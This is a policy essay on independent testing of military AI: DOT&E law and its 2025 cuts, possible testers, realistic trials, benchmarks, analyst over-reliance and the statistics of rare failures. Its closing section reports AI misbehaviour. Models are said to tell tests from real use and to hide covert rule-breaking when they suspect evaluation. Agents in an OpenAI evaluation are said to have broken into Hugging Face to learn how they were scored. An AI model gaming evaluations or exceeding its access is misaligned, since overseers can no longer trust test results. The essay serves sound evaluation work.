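The law, now section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers all four kinds of independence, some better than others. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the current text and its history. The director is a civilian whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and the director's staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition. Since 1987 the law has also let the director advise on developmental testing but not run it, so Congress rejected the panel's idea of putting one official in charge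 of both developmental and operational testing.

The law lets the director see any department record that the director considers necessary and send observers to any operational test. It originally had the director report to the Secretary "directly, without intervening review or approval". Congress struck that sentence in 1993, then a year later gave the director the right to send views to the Secretary and deputy secretary without anyone's consent. Congress must also receive the director's report on a major program exactly as the Secretary received it. The Secretary may attach comments but can't rewrite it. The President can dismiss the director but has to tell both houses of Congress why.

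Testers have less protection from the buyer's budget. DOT&E has its own line in the President's budget, but the program under test pays for the test itself, so a program manager who is short of money has a reason to want a smaller one. The main safeguard is that DOT&E must approve the plan and its funding before a major program's operational test can begin. In December 2025 Congress also told the director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. That may mean little more than delivering reports in time for decisions, but it could also give an impatient acquisition official something to cite in an argument with a tester.

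### What contractors may not do

According to PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, a separate law, section 4171, bars employees of the system's contractor from helping to conduct the operational test that a major weapon program must undergo before full-rate production. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* date the ban to 1986. A year later Congress exempted contractor staff whom the department plans to use in combat to operate, maintain or support the system.

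The exception is sensible, because a test without those people would be unrealistic. If an integrator's engineers will sit beside intelligence analysts every day once a language model is in service, rewording questions that the model handles badly, the test should include the same number of engineers doing the same work. If the engineers come only for the test, their help will make the results better than the analysts will get in service.

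A stricter rule, also in Section 4171, bars a contractor that helped develop, produce or test a system from helping to set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance in that system's operational test. In 1992 Congress added an exemption, which now covers contractors whose only role was testing for the government. A lab would break the rule if it wrote the questions on which the department judged the lab's model and the model were part of a system that the law covers. Both restrictions were written with large weapon programs in mind, so whether they cover particular AI systems is a separate question.

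### The argument for an outsider

The usual case for independent testing depends on four premises:

1. The people who build and buy a system gain if it passes.
2. That gain affects which tests they run and how they read the results.
3. An outside tester does not share the gain.
4. The outside tester is competent and has access to the system and its data.

If all four are true, an outsider's verdict should carry more weight than the builder's or the buyer's.

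A builder has an incentive to see its product pass, but a company that expects to be in business for decades also has some reason to find faults early, since a failure in the field may lose it later contracts. Commercial AI labs have millions of other customers they could lose. The risk of losing business encourages builders to look for faults only if people hear about the failures, and a failure on a classified network may never become public.

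The second premise can hold even if no one is dishonest. Suppose a model answers 80% of analysts' questions correctly, and its builder tests it on ten equally hard sets of 200 questions. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The best of the ten will be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. If the builder shows the customer only that set, the model will appear about 84% accurate, even though every answer in the set is genuine. An outsider can't detect this from the best set alone, but could average the scores if given all ten.

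Testers with a stake in the result do not always favor the program. The Army's own experimenters found the Sergeant York ineffective. The premise is only that a stake tends to bias testing, and the Osprey program, which cut tests to save time, shows how this can happen through omission.

Outside testers have interests too. If DOT&E approves a weapon that later kills its crew, the mistake will be obvious, but few people will notice if it delays a good weapon by six months. This probably makes testers too cautious. They may also want to keep their budgets or stay on good terms with whoever grants them access. Outside testing is still useful because testers' interests differ from the builder's, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

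The fourth premise is the weakest. The 1970 staff report cited an old saying among managers that organisation hardly matters if the people are good, but said that good operational testers were in very short supply. An incompetent outsider may be worse than a competent insider, because officials will trust the outsider more. The shortage is presumably more severe for frontier models, since the people who understand a model best usually work for the company that trained it or for a competitor.

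### The case for joining the tests up

Critics of separate operational testing rightly object that an independent test of a finished system finds faults when they are most expensive to repair. The 1970 staff saw this problem too and wanted operational evaluation to begin with the first statement of requirements. They doubted that tests of production systems could be done in time for a decision on whether to start production. Duplication is another problem. The panel complained in its main report that the Air Force's successive categories of test repeated one another and took too long.

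Frank Kendall, who oversaw acquisition under President Obama, has made a moderate version of the complaint. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), he said that DOT&E adds value but "is burdensome", and that scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown over the years. William LaPlante, who held a similar post under President Biden, answered that program managers and builders may not tell you whether you tested properly, but DOT&E would.

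DOT&E now accepts much of the criticism. In its March 2026 annual report, it called for measures to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the silos that separate contractor, developmental and operational tests. It wants to use data from a system's whole life, including the contractor's own tests and early use in the field, and to involve operational testers while requirements are still in draft. The proposal is reasonable on its merits, and the National Research Council recommended combining developmental and operational test data in 1998. Carroll Quade, who signed the report, was performing the director's duties without Senate confirmation as director, and wrote that the office had kept its independence. A sceptic might still suspect that Quade was agreeing with the Secretary, who had ordered deep cuts a few months earlier.

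Most of the disagreement disappears if testers share data but judge it separately. Developmental and operational testers can use the same range, instruments and records. A developer's log of 5,000 questions that analysts asked a prototype is valuable to both. Each group can then decide for itself which trials were valid, what counts as a correct answer, and whether the result is good enough. DOT&E and the services drew different conclusions from largely the same data on the Sergeant York and the Osprey, which was useful because nobody required the evaluators to agree.

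For sharing to work, however, the independent evaluators need the raw records, including runs the developer discarded, and they need to know which version produced them. They also need a way to request trials the developer never ran, because analysis cannot make up for a missing test condition.

Congress met only part of this in December 2025, when it created an alternative test route for new software programs and others that the Secretary chooses. Programs on this route don't need a test master plan or the usual initial operational test. The services plan developmental and operational testing together, and the government owns all the raw data. For the programs it oversees, DOT&E gets unrestricted access to those data and gives its own evaluation of them, but it can't require a particular test plan or approve the tests in advance. If nobody tested a system with tired analysts on a slow network,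 for example, DOT&E could report the omission but couldn't require the test.

### What the 2025 cuts left

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink. He called some of its work redundant and not required by law, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Published accounts of the cuts give different numbers, mostly because they count different things.

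| What was counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, GAO's total | 126 (106 filled) | 30 |
| Authorised civilian posts, GAO's breakdown by area | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Staff, in press reports at the time | 94 | 45 or 46, including 15 military |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 in 2024 | 173 in 2025 |

The first row comes from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) and gives the largest cut, about 76%. The cut was about 72% if only filled posts are counted. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* used the figure of 94, which is probably an earlier count of people at work, and included military staff in the number remaining. This is why the same order halved the office in one account and removed about three quarters of it in the other.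 The breakdown by area does not account for 37 of the 126 posts, perhaps because it omits some administrative staff. It shows that DOT&E later regained 15 civilian posts, six of them in space and strategic warfare. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 4, then to 5.

DOT&E's oversight list must have had 173 programs left after the office removed 90 following the order. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 265 programs for 2024 and 173 for 2025, a net fall of 92, and timing could account for the two beyond the 90 removals. Breaking Defense instead reported 173 as the count in May 2025, before the removals, which would leave 83. Some of the removed programs had been cancelled or merged, so not all 90 lost oversight they still needed.

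The workload, measured roughly as programs per authorised civilian post, rose from about 2 to nearly 6, then fell to about 4 as posts returned. This understates the change because the order also ended support from 100 to 200 contract staff, many of them at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the government. The institute also managed the department's raw test data. GAO reported that DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing those data for about two months after the institute's contract stopped.

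GAO also found that DOT&E had lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. This matters a great deal for language models on secret networks, because an evaluator with the legal right to read such a system's records may still need a cleared room with a terminal to do so.

DOT&E's staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programs, or for programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They had an interest in saying so, and GAO did not identify a specific fault that anyone had missed because of the cuts. There is strong evidence that DOT&E has lost capacity, but the effect on weapons may take years to appear. A former senior defense official told Defense One that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, since the services run the tests and write the first evaluations. That is a fair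 point about safety, but DOT&E's main contribution is a second judgment.

The right to report has weakened too. By the end of July 2026, the department had removed the unclassified annual reports from DOT&E's website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Congress still receives its copies, but the press and outside experts have lost the easiest way to check what officials tell them.

At about 45 people, DOT&E is close to the size the 1970 staff proposed, as supporters of the cuts could point out. But the proposed group would have had a substantial test budget and research contracts to draw on, and it was not meant to approve every major program's test plan. In December 2025 Congress restored some of that support on paper by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties and confirming that the office could hire research centres like the Institute for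 Defense Analyses.

### Three developers of one AI system

A language model on a classified network has at least three developers. The lab trained the model, the integrator connected it to secret documents and built the screen analysts see, and a government office chose the uses and set the deadlines. Each made decisions that a test could show to be wrong. The Super Intelligence Office can run excellent developmental tests, but it is under pressure to get AI to users quickly. An operational test whose schedule depended on that office would therefore not be independent of the buyer.

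Whether a tester is independent also depends on what is being tested. An integrator comparing three labs' models for use in its software has no obvious reason to prefer one lab, so its ranking may be quite trustworthy. But it is a poor judge of whether analysts do better work with its software than without it, because it gains if the software does well. A rival lab would also be a poor judge of a competitor's model, since it gains if the model fails.

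Access to an AI model is more complicated than access to a missile because the lab controls the model's internal workings and training history, while the government controls the classified documents, the users and the records of what they asked. An outsider may need the company's cooperation to examine the model and a security clearance to watch anyone use it, and few organisations have both.

### Who could do it

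The services' operational test agencies are separate from the program offices, already work with classified systems, and can borrow soldiers and analysts who resemble the eventual users. But they belong to the service that wants the system, and LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's test centre would have the clout to get a fault fixed without DOT&E's support. They also do not cover every user, since much classified AI work takes place in intelligence agencies.

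Some of those agencies do their own testing. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, has built a computing environment to check the AI models it uses for tasks such as assigning satellites to targets, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026). The office probably knows its own work better than any outsider. But it is judging tools it has already decided to adopt, and the 1970 staff's doubts about users as testers also apply here.

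The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small evaluation group in the Commerce Department, so it neither builds nor buys military AI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, including some of models that the companies never released, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. That is more relevant experience than most military testers can have. However, CAISI depends on agreements with the companies for access, and it evaluates the model separately from the system it's used in. Testing how well a model answers difficult questions won't reveal, for example, that an integrator gave it outdated documents.

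CAISI may no longer be free to publish its findings on frontier models. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing them, and asked the officials to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If the reports are right, CAISI is still separate from model builders but has lost much of its ability to tell anyone outside the government what it found.

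An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks. The order told the NSA and two other agencies to create a classified test of how well advanced models can hack computers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered", and developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the order forbids mandatory licensing and that the White House has excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

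The NSA has the clearances, computing power and expertise to test models, and it doesn't work for any of the companies that build them. But it is also an eager customer. Its deputy director said that it wants access to all the models, and in April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview while its parent, the Defense Department, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief wants AI to help analysts sort through the data the agency collects. The NSA might therefore be reluctant to conclude that a useful model is unfit for its own analysts. This conflict of interest is less serious for the narrower question of whether a model is good at hacking.

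Developers may never learn how the NSA assessed them. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can't see or contest the test that puts it in the covered category (Breaking Defense, 2026). Secrecy does prevent labs from training their models on the test questions. But without an outside reviewer, a mistake in the test could go unnoticed for years. The NSA could let cleared experts from another agency check the test without showing it to the labs.

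Spy agencies and the Commerce Department also disagreed in the spring over who should lead testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described talks about having the Pentagon lead safety tests for AI across federal, state and local government. The Pentagon could be a fairly neutral judge of a state tax office's chatbot, but not of one it had bought for its own commanders.

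The UK AI Security Institute, a research body in Britain's science ministry, is more independent of the American buyer than any US agency is. It tests frontier models, often before release, with access that companies grant voluntarily. It could give a useful second opinion on a model that both countries plan to use. But it couldn't watch US analysts work with secret documents without a special agreement, so it can't replace an operational tester.

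METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, shows what a private reviewer can do. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their users' or developer's interests. Anthropic gave METR both the full draft of the risk report and the version redacted for publication.

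METR's October 2026 review is the most informative. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

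A private reviewer can therefore examine material that the public never sees and publish its own opinion. But Anthropic had agreed to the review, and a company that expected a worse result might refuse. The review was also not an operational test, because METR judged a developer's argument about its models in general and did not watch typical users try to do a job with a particular deployed system.

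METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, states that, except where noted, the removed passages contained nothing important to its conclusions. A similar statement would suit DOT&E's annual report, which already has to have an unclassified version when the original is classified. Readers without clearances would then at least know whether the missing material was important to the report's conclusions.

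For a language model on a secret network, the best available arrangement is probably for a service test agency to run a trial with cleared analysts, DOT&E to evaluate the trial separately, and specialists from CAISI or a private group to examine the model. Section 4171 may rule out some private specialists, because it bars DOT&E from hiring advisers who have already tested the same system for a military department or another defense contractor, and OpenAI, Google and xAI are all defense contractors now. Lawyers could argue over whether a commercial model and the military system built around it are the same system. DOT&E's director can waive the rule in writing after taking steps to ensure the adviser's impartiality, and the department's inspector general must review each waiver.

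## What makes a test realistic

A fully independent tester can still run a test that is of little use to the buyer. The M16's early trials, for example, used a different powder from the one the Army later issued. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) states that test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as the test article, conditions, sampled points and measures all correspond to operational reality.

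A test is realistic to the extent that its users, tasks, data, workload, adversary and surrounding systems match those in service. No test matches in all six respects, and a mismatch matters only if it would change the result. Firing a missile in Arizona when it will be used in Poland probably would not change the result, but having the manufacturer's technician aim it rather than a soldier would. A realistic test is also not necessarily a hard one. A language model may do better on exam questions that most officers would fail than on a folder of badly scanned reports that contradict one another.

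### What has to match

A realistic trial uses the people whom units would ordinarily assign to the job, such as an analyst who uses a language model to summarise the night's reports about a foreign port, or a planner who uses one to draft options for moving supplies. They should have the same training that their units will get. Volunteers and the integrator's staff are less representative, because volunteers are probably keener on AI than their colleagues and the integrator's staff already know which prompts work. Some of the users should also have had months of practice, because a trial of first-day users mostly measures the training course.

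Summarising a single document is the easiest task to test, but an analyst's work begins with deciding what to ask and ends with a judgment that someone else will rely on. The kind of document also matters, because a good summary of a manual drops the repetition, while a good summary of intelligence reports keeps the one report that disagrees with the rest. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot what a military might want summarised, and the resulting list included technical manuals, policy documents, operational reports and intelligence briefings.

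Intelligence Community Directive 203 already calls for American intelligence analysis to be objective, independent of politics and traceable to sources. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* raises the question of how to verify that a model's summaries meet these standards. Pfaff (2026), of the National Intelligence University, argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that writing with AI may push analysts towards mainstream interpretations, although the standards value dissent. Pfaff does not test this experimentally, but testers could do so by choosing cases in which the minority report was right and counting how often the finished product still includes it.

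A realistic test also divides the work between people and the model as it will be divided in use. The CIA has produced its first intelligence report without human involvement and plans to build "AI co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). A trial in which an analyst reviews every draft is weak evidence of how a system will perform without that review.

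Realistic data are repetitive, full of abbreviations and partly wrong. They are also hard to use for scoring, because the cases with known outcomes are mostly old, and a model's training data may have included how an old crisis ended. Recent secret reports avoid this problem, but nobody may know yet which of them were true. Scoring summaries is manageable, since cleared analysts can read every document and agree on what a good summary should contain. Forecasts and plans are much harder to score, and testers may have to use an invented exercise that only imitates a real case.

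*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip checking automated advice when they have a lot to attend to. Commanders who strike 340 targets a day presumably have that kind of workload, so people would miss fewer errors in a trial that gave them one question at a time in a quiet room than they would on a real shift.

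A realistic test of a model for intelligence analysis should include deception, just as the opponent in a mock battle hides and lays smoke. Adversaries plant false reports and may write them to mislead a language model. Human review is a doubtful safeguard against this. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Rheault et al., 2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in its field. The only directly relevant evidence the paper found was an experiment in which ten expert reviewers judged adversarial cyber-threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones. Ten reviewers are too few to settle the matter, but the result justifies having a separate team write misleading reports for the trial.

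The surrounding systems include the search tool that selects which documents the model sees, the user's permissions, the speed of the network and the help desk. A weak help desk was one reason the military's electronic health record system performed poorly in 2017. For an agent with memory, the surrounding systems also include its past work.

### Two military benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks on military subjects are hard to judge by this definition of realism because their questions can closely resemble the job.

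*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model was told to act as the commander and write a course of action. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three were large models that anyone can download, and three were small enough to run on a laptop. Each plan was scored from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, and checked separately for compliance with the law of war.

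Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a score of 0.84 and legal compliance of 92.0%. The weakest model, a small Llama, scored 0.17 with 31.0% compliance. Claude's score fell to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they instead replaced 40% of the tactical details with contradictory reports. The models tended to choose one account and ignore the conflict, which would be a serious fault in an intelligence summary.

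The judges were three of the nine language models being tested, and they used checklists written by military law experts. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models using these checklists agreed with human experts about 89% of the time, compared with 71% without them. Claude's lead of 3.5 percentage points over GPT-5.4 Pro on legal compliance may be due to judging errors, but the gap between the commercial models and the small ones is far too wide for that. Some models may also have recognised the battles. The researchers discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but their more rigorous check needed access that only the downloadable models allow.

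The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia. This pattern might not carry over to military use, because a vendor may set different limits in a version for the armed forces. Testers would have to repeat the test on the version that analysts will use.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models' knowledge of the rules in the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps training material on rules of engagement, and the department's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned passages from these documents into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. The paper reports testing 21 models, but the published results list 20. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, and few models refused any questions.

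One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what the main constraint is. The correct option states the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An officer in that position usually knows the rule already and has to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive, given uncertain intelligence about the target. Each question has only three options, so a model that guessed would get a third of them right. Models most often missed the questions GPT drafted and least often missed those Gemini drafted, so the scores depend somewhat on which model drafted the questions.

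Even with perfect questions, the results would still be developmental evidence, because nobody in either study used a model to do a job. Neither study had an analyst, an integrator's software, a real deadline or an opponent, and the models in both are now some way behind the best available. A developer can run a benchmark every night and adjust the model until the score improves, so benchmarks are excellent for finding faults but a poor basis for a final judgment.

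Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers use ARMOR 2025 to screen models before they join a secure network. This is sensible if officers can reject a model for a low score but don't admit one on a high score alone. Johns and colleagues warn against reading a strong result as readiness for autonomous use, and Li and colleagues likewise limit their claims to basic decision-making and legal compliance. Their findings are most useful for planning an operational test, which should include many contradictory reports if such reports halve a model's score.

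### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. In practice, an analyst may ask the same question on different days, and a colleague may word it differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured whether models are right every time. It used 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

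The best five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%. Differences between models that were small on a single try became large on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on 16 in a row.

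The results also suggest that testers learn more by rewording a question than by repeating it. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try, and got the same question right four times running in 97.5% of cases. If the tries had been independent, the second figure would have been about 91.5% (0.978⁴), so asking this model an identical question again reveals very little. However, a model that failed one variant of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others.

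Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during drafting, so the 86% doesn't predict performance in an office. People working with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how consistent they were. The study shows that single-try scores hide inconsistency, but not that an analyst would be more consistent than the model.

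Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a tool that reads maps or charts needs separate tests with images. Results also depended heavily on how much computing a model could use for reasoning. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Computing power is scarce on classified networks, so an integrator could easily choose a lower setting than the one in the vendor's published results. The test article therefore needs the same setting that analysts will get.

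### The analyst and the model together

A good analyst with a good model can do worse than the model alone. To see how, take a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly with probability *a*. Let *o* be over-reliance, which *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines as the share of the model's wrong answers that the user adopts, and let *u* be the share of its correct answers that the user rejects. The pair is then right with probability

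*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

If the model is right 90% of the time and the analyst rejects 10% of its correct answers but adopts 60% of its wrong ones, the pair is right only 85% of the time. If the analyst rejects 2% of the correct answers and adopts 40% of the wrong ones, the pair is right about 94% of the time. Neither the model's accuracy nor the analyst's own accuracy is enough to predict which will happen.

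The closest evidence about officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds where the advice was attributed to an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

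Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so comparing two studies of over-reliance requires checking what each rate is a share of. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The difference in over-reliance remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Both groups failed to switch to a correct answer in about 45% of trials, but this includes people who felt sure of their first answer.

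Rejecting good advice from a system can be as dangerous as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. A good developmental result may therefore make users check the adviser's output less. Testers should tell participants in an operational trial exactly what users in service will be told about earlier tests.

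Results from cadets and aircraft outlines may not apply to serving analysts working with intelligence summaries. Medical experiments have tested working professionals, and some found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

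The effort needed to check an AI's output seems to matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. An analyst who would have to open twelve documents to check one sentence is in the same position.

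Explanations from the model are not a reliable remedy. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a study in which people checked AI-generated answers against source documents. Some had the full text, some saw a few retrieved passages, and some read a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People who saw the passages worked faster than those with the full text, and the quality of their work was comparable. People who read the explanations also worked fast, but they trusted the AI too much and were less accurate. What an integrator shows beside a summary could therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

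Human review sometimes works well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually identified the fabrications, and doctors with the model made fewer errors overall than those without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Because results vary this much, testers can only find out how analysts will do with a particular system by watching them use it and comparing their work with that of similar analysts who don't have it.

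Testing whether analysts catch a model's errors gets harder as models improve. If a model errs in 2% of tasks, 300 tasks will contain only about six errors, too few to measure how many the analysts catch. Testers can plant more errors, but frequent errors put people on their guard. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Planting errors may therefore make analysts look more careful than they will be in service. A reasonable compromise is to plant few errors and use more analysts, which costs more.

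### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the failure that worries the testers is rare, such as a summary that reverses the meaning of a report and gets past the analyst. If it happens with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *p*, the testers need this chance to be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

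*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a failure, since *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298.1. The 45 straight successes in the National Research Council's study come from the same reasoning with a looser threshold. If one trial fails, the testers can still make the claim, but they need 473 trials in total.

Repeated trials with the same person are rarely independent. An analyst who skims in one trial will probably skim in the others, so ten trials with that analyst provide less information than single trials with ten different analysts. The correlation *ρ* measures this resemblance. It is 0 if trials by the same person are no more alike than any others, and 1 if each person's trials all come out the same. With *m* trials per person, the equivalent number of independent trials is roughly the actual number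 divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If 30 analysts do ten trials each, and the correlation between each analyst's trials is 0.2, the 300 trials carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 107, independent ones. If no failures occur, the testers can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/107), or about 2.8%. A manager who saw "300 trials, no failures" would probably assume a limit close to 1%.

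Giving the same 30 analysts more work hardly helps. Even with unlimited trials each, they would provide the equivalent of at most 30 / 0.2, or 150, independent trials, and the bound would stay at about 2%. To get below 1% with ten trials each, the testers would need 84 analysts, which may be more than the whole staff of a small intelligence unit.

Reworded questions cluster in a similar way. Within the families in *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation was 0.09 to 0.20 for the twelve best models. If those values held for an analyst's questions, 75 questions in four wordings each would be equivalent to about 188 to 236 independent trials. If the model had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would then be 1.3 to 1.6%.

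The testers also cannot learn the correlation from a trial without failures, because all the results are the same. They have to estimate it from earlier developmental tests, which produce more failures, or assume a cautious value before the trial. The divisor is an approximation that works better for averages than for very rare events. The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test, so successes on clean reports, however many, do not show that the model can handle contradictory ones.

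### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Some soldiers behave better in a trial because they know they are being tested. A language model's behavior can also change if it can distinguish a test from real use, an ability called test awareness. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Test questions often differ from real ones in how tidy they are, how they are worded or whether they contain an obvious temptation, and a model can detect these differences as it does other patterns in text.

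Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given a random pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Both recognised tests more easily when the transcript showed a model working as an agent. Current models are much more capable and may well do better.

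A model that recognises a test could look safer in it than it is in service. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examined covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the study found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common.

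Models may also act on the knowledge that someone is scoring them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Richard and colleagues treat the evaluation failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July as symptoms of testing practice that is still largely improvised for such models.

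How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on what the test measures. If the task is to summarise reports about a port, the model has no obvious way to do better beyond taking more care. The risk of a misleading result is larger when the test measures conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions when breaking them would finish the job sooner. Testers should be most suspicious when these tests find no misconduct, especially if the scenario was artificial. They can check the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, but the model may have noticed the test without mentioning it.

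An older remedy is the unannounced test, in which inspectors arrive without notice so that a unit has no time to prepare. This is still useful with language models, because analysts who don't know when the test is happening will check the model's work about as carefully as they usually do. But withholding notice doesn't affect the model, because any clues it gets come from the text and tools it is given. The test material therefore has to look like ordinary work.

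Airport screening machines sometimes insert a picture of a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then display a notice that it was a test. An intelligence unit could similarly put a question with a known answer into an analyst's normal queue, in the same format and with the same documents as the rest. This tests the analyst and the model together, under a real workload. The method needs strict rules, because a planted report left in the database could mislead someone making a real decision. The airport system avoids this by revealing the test immediately afterwards.

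Sampling real work is more realistic still, because there is no test for the model to recognise. Reviewers pick the model's finished summaries at random, and other analysts redo them from the original documents without seeing the model's versions. If the error rate in this sample differs greatly from the rate in the formal trial, the trial was unrepresentative. The cause would still be unclear, because test awareness, easier data or better-rested analysts in the trial could each produce the difference.

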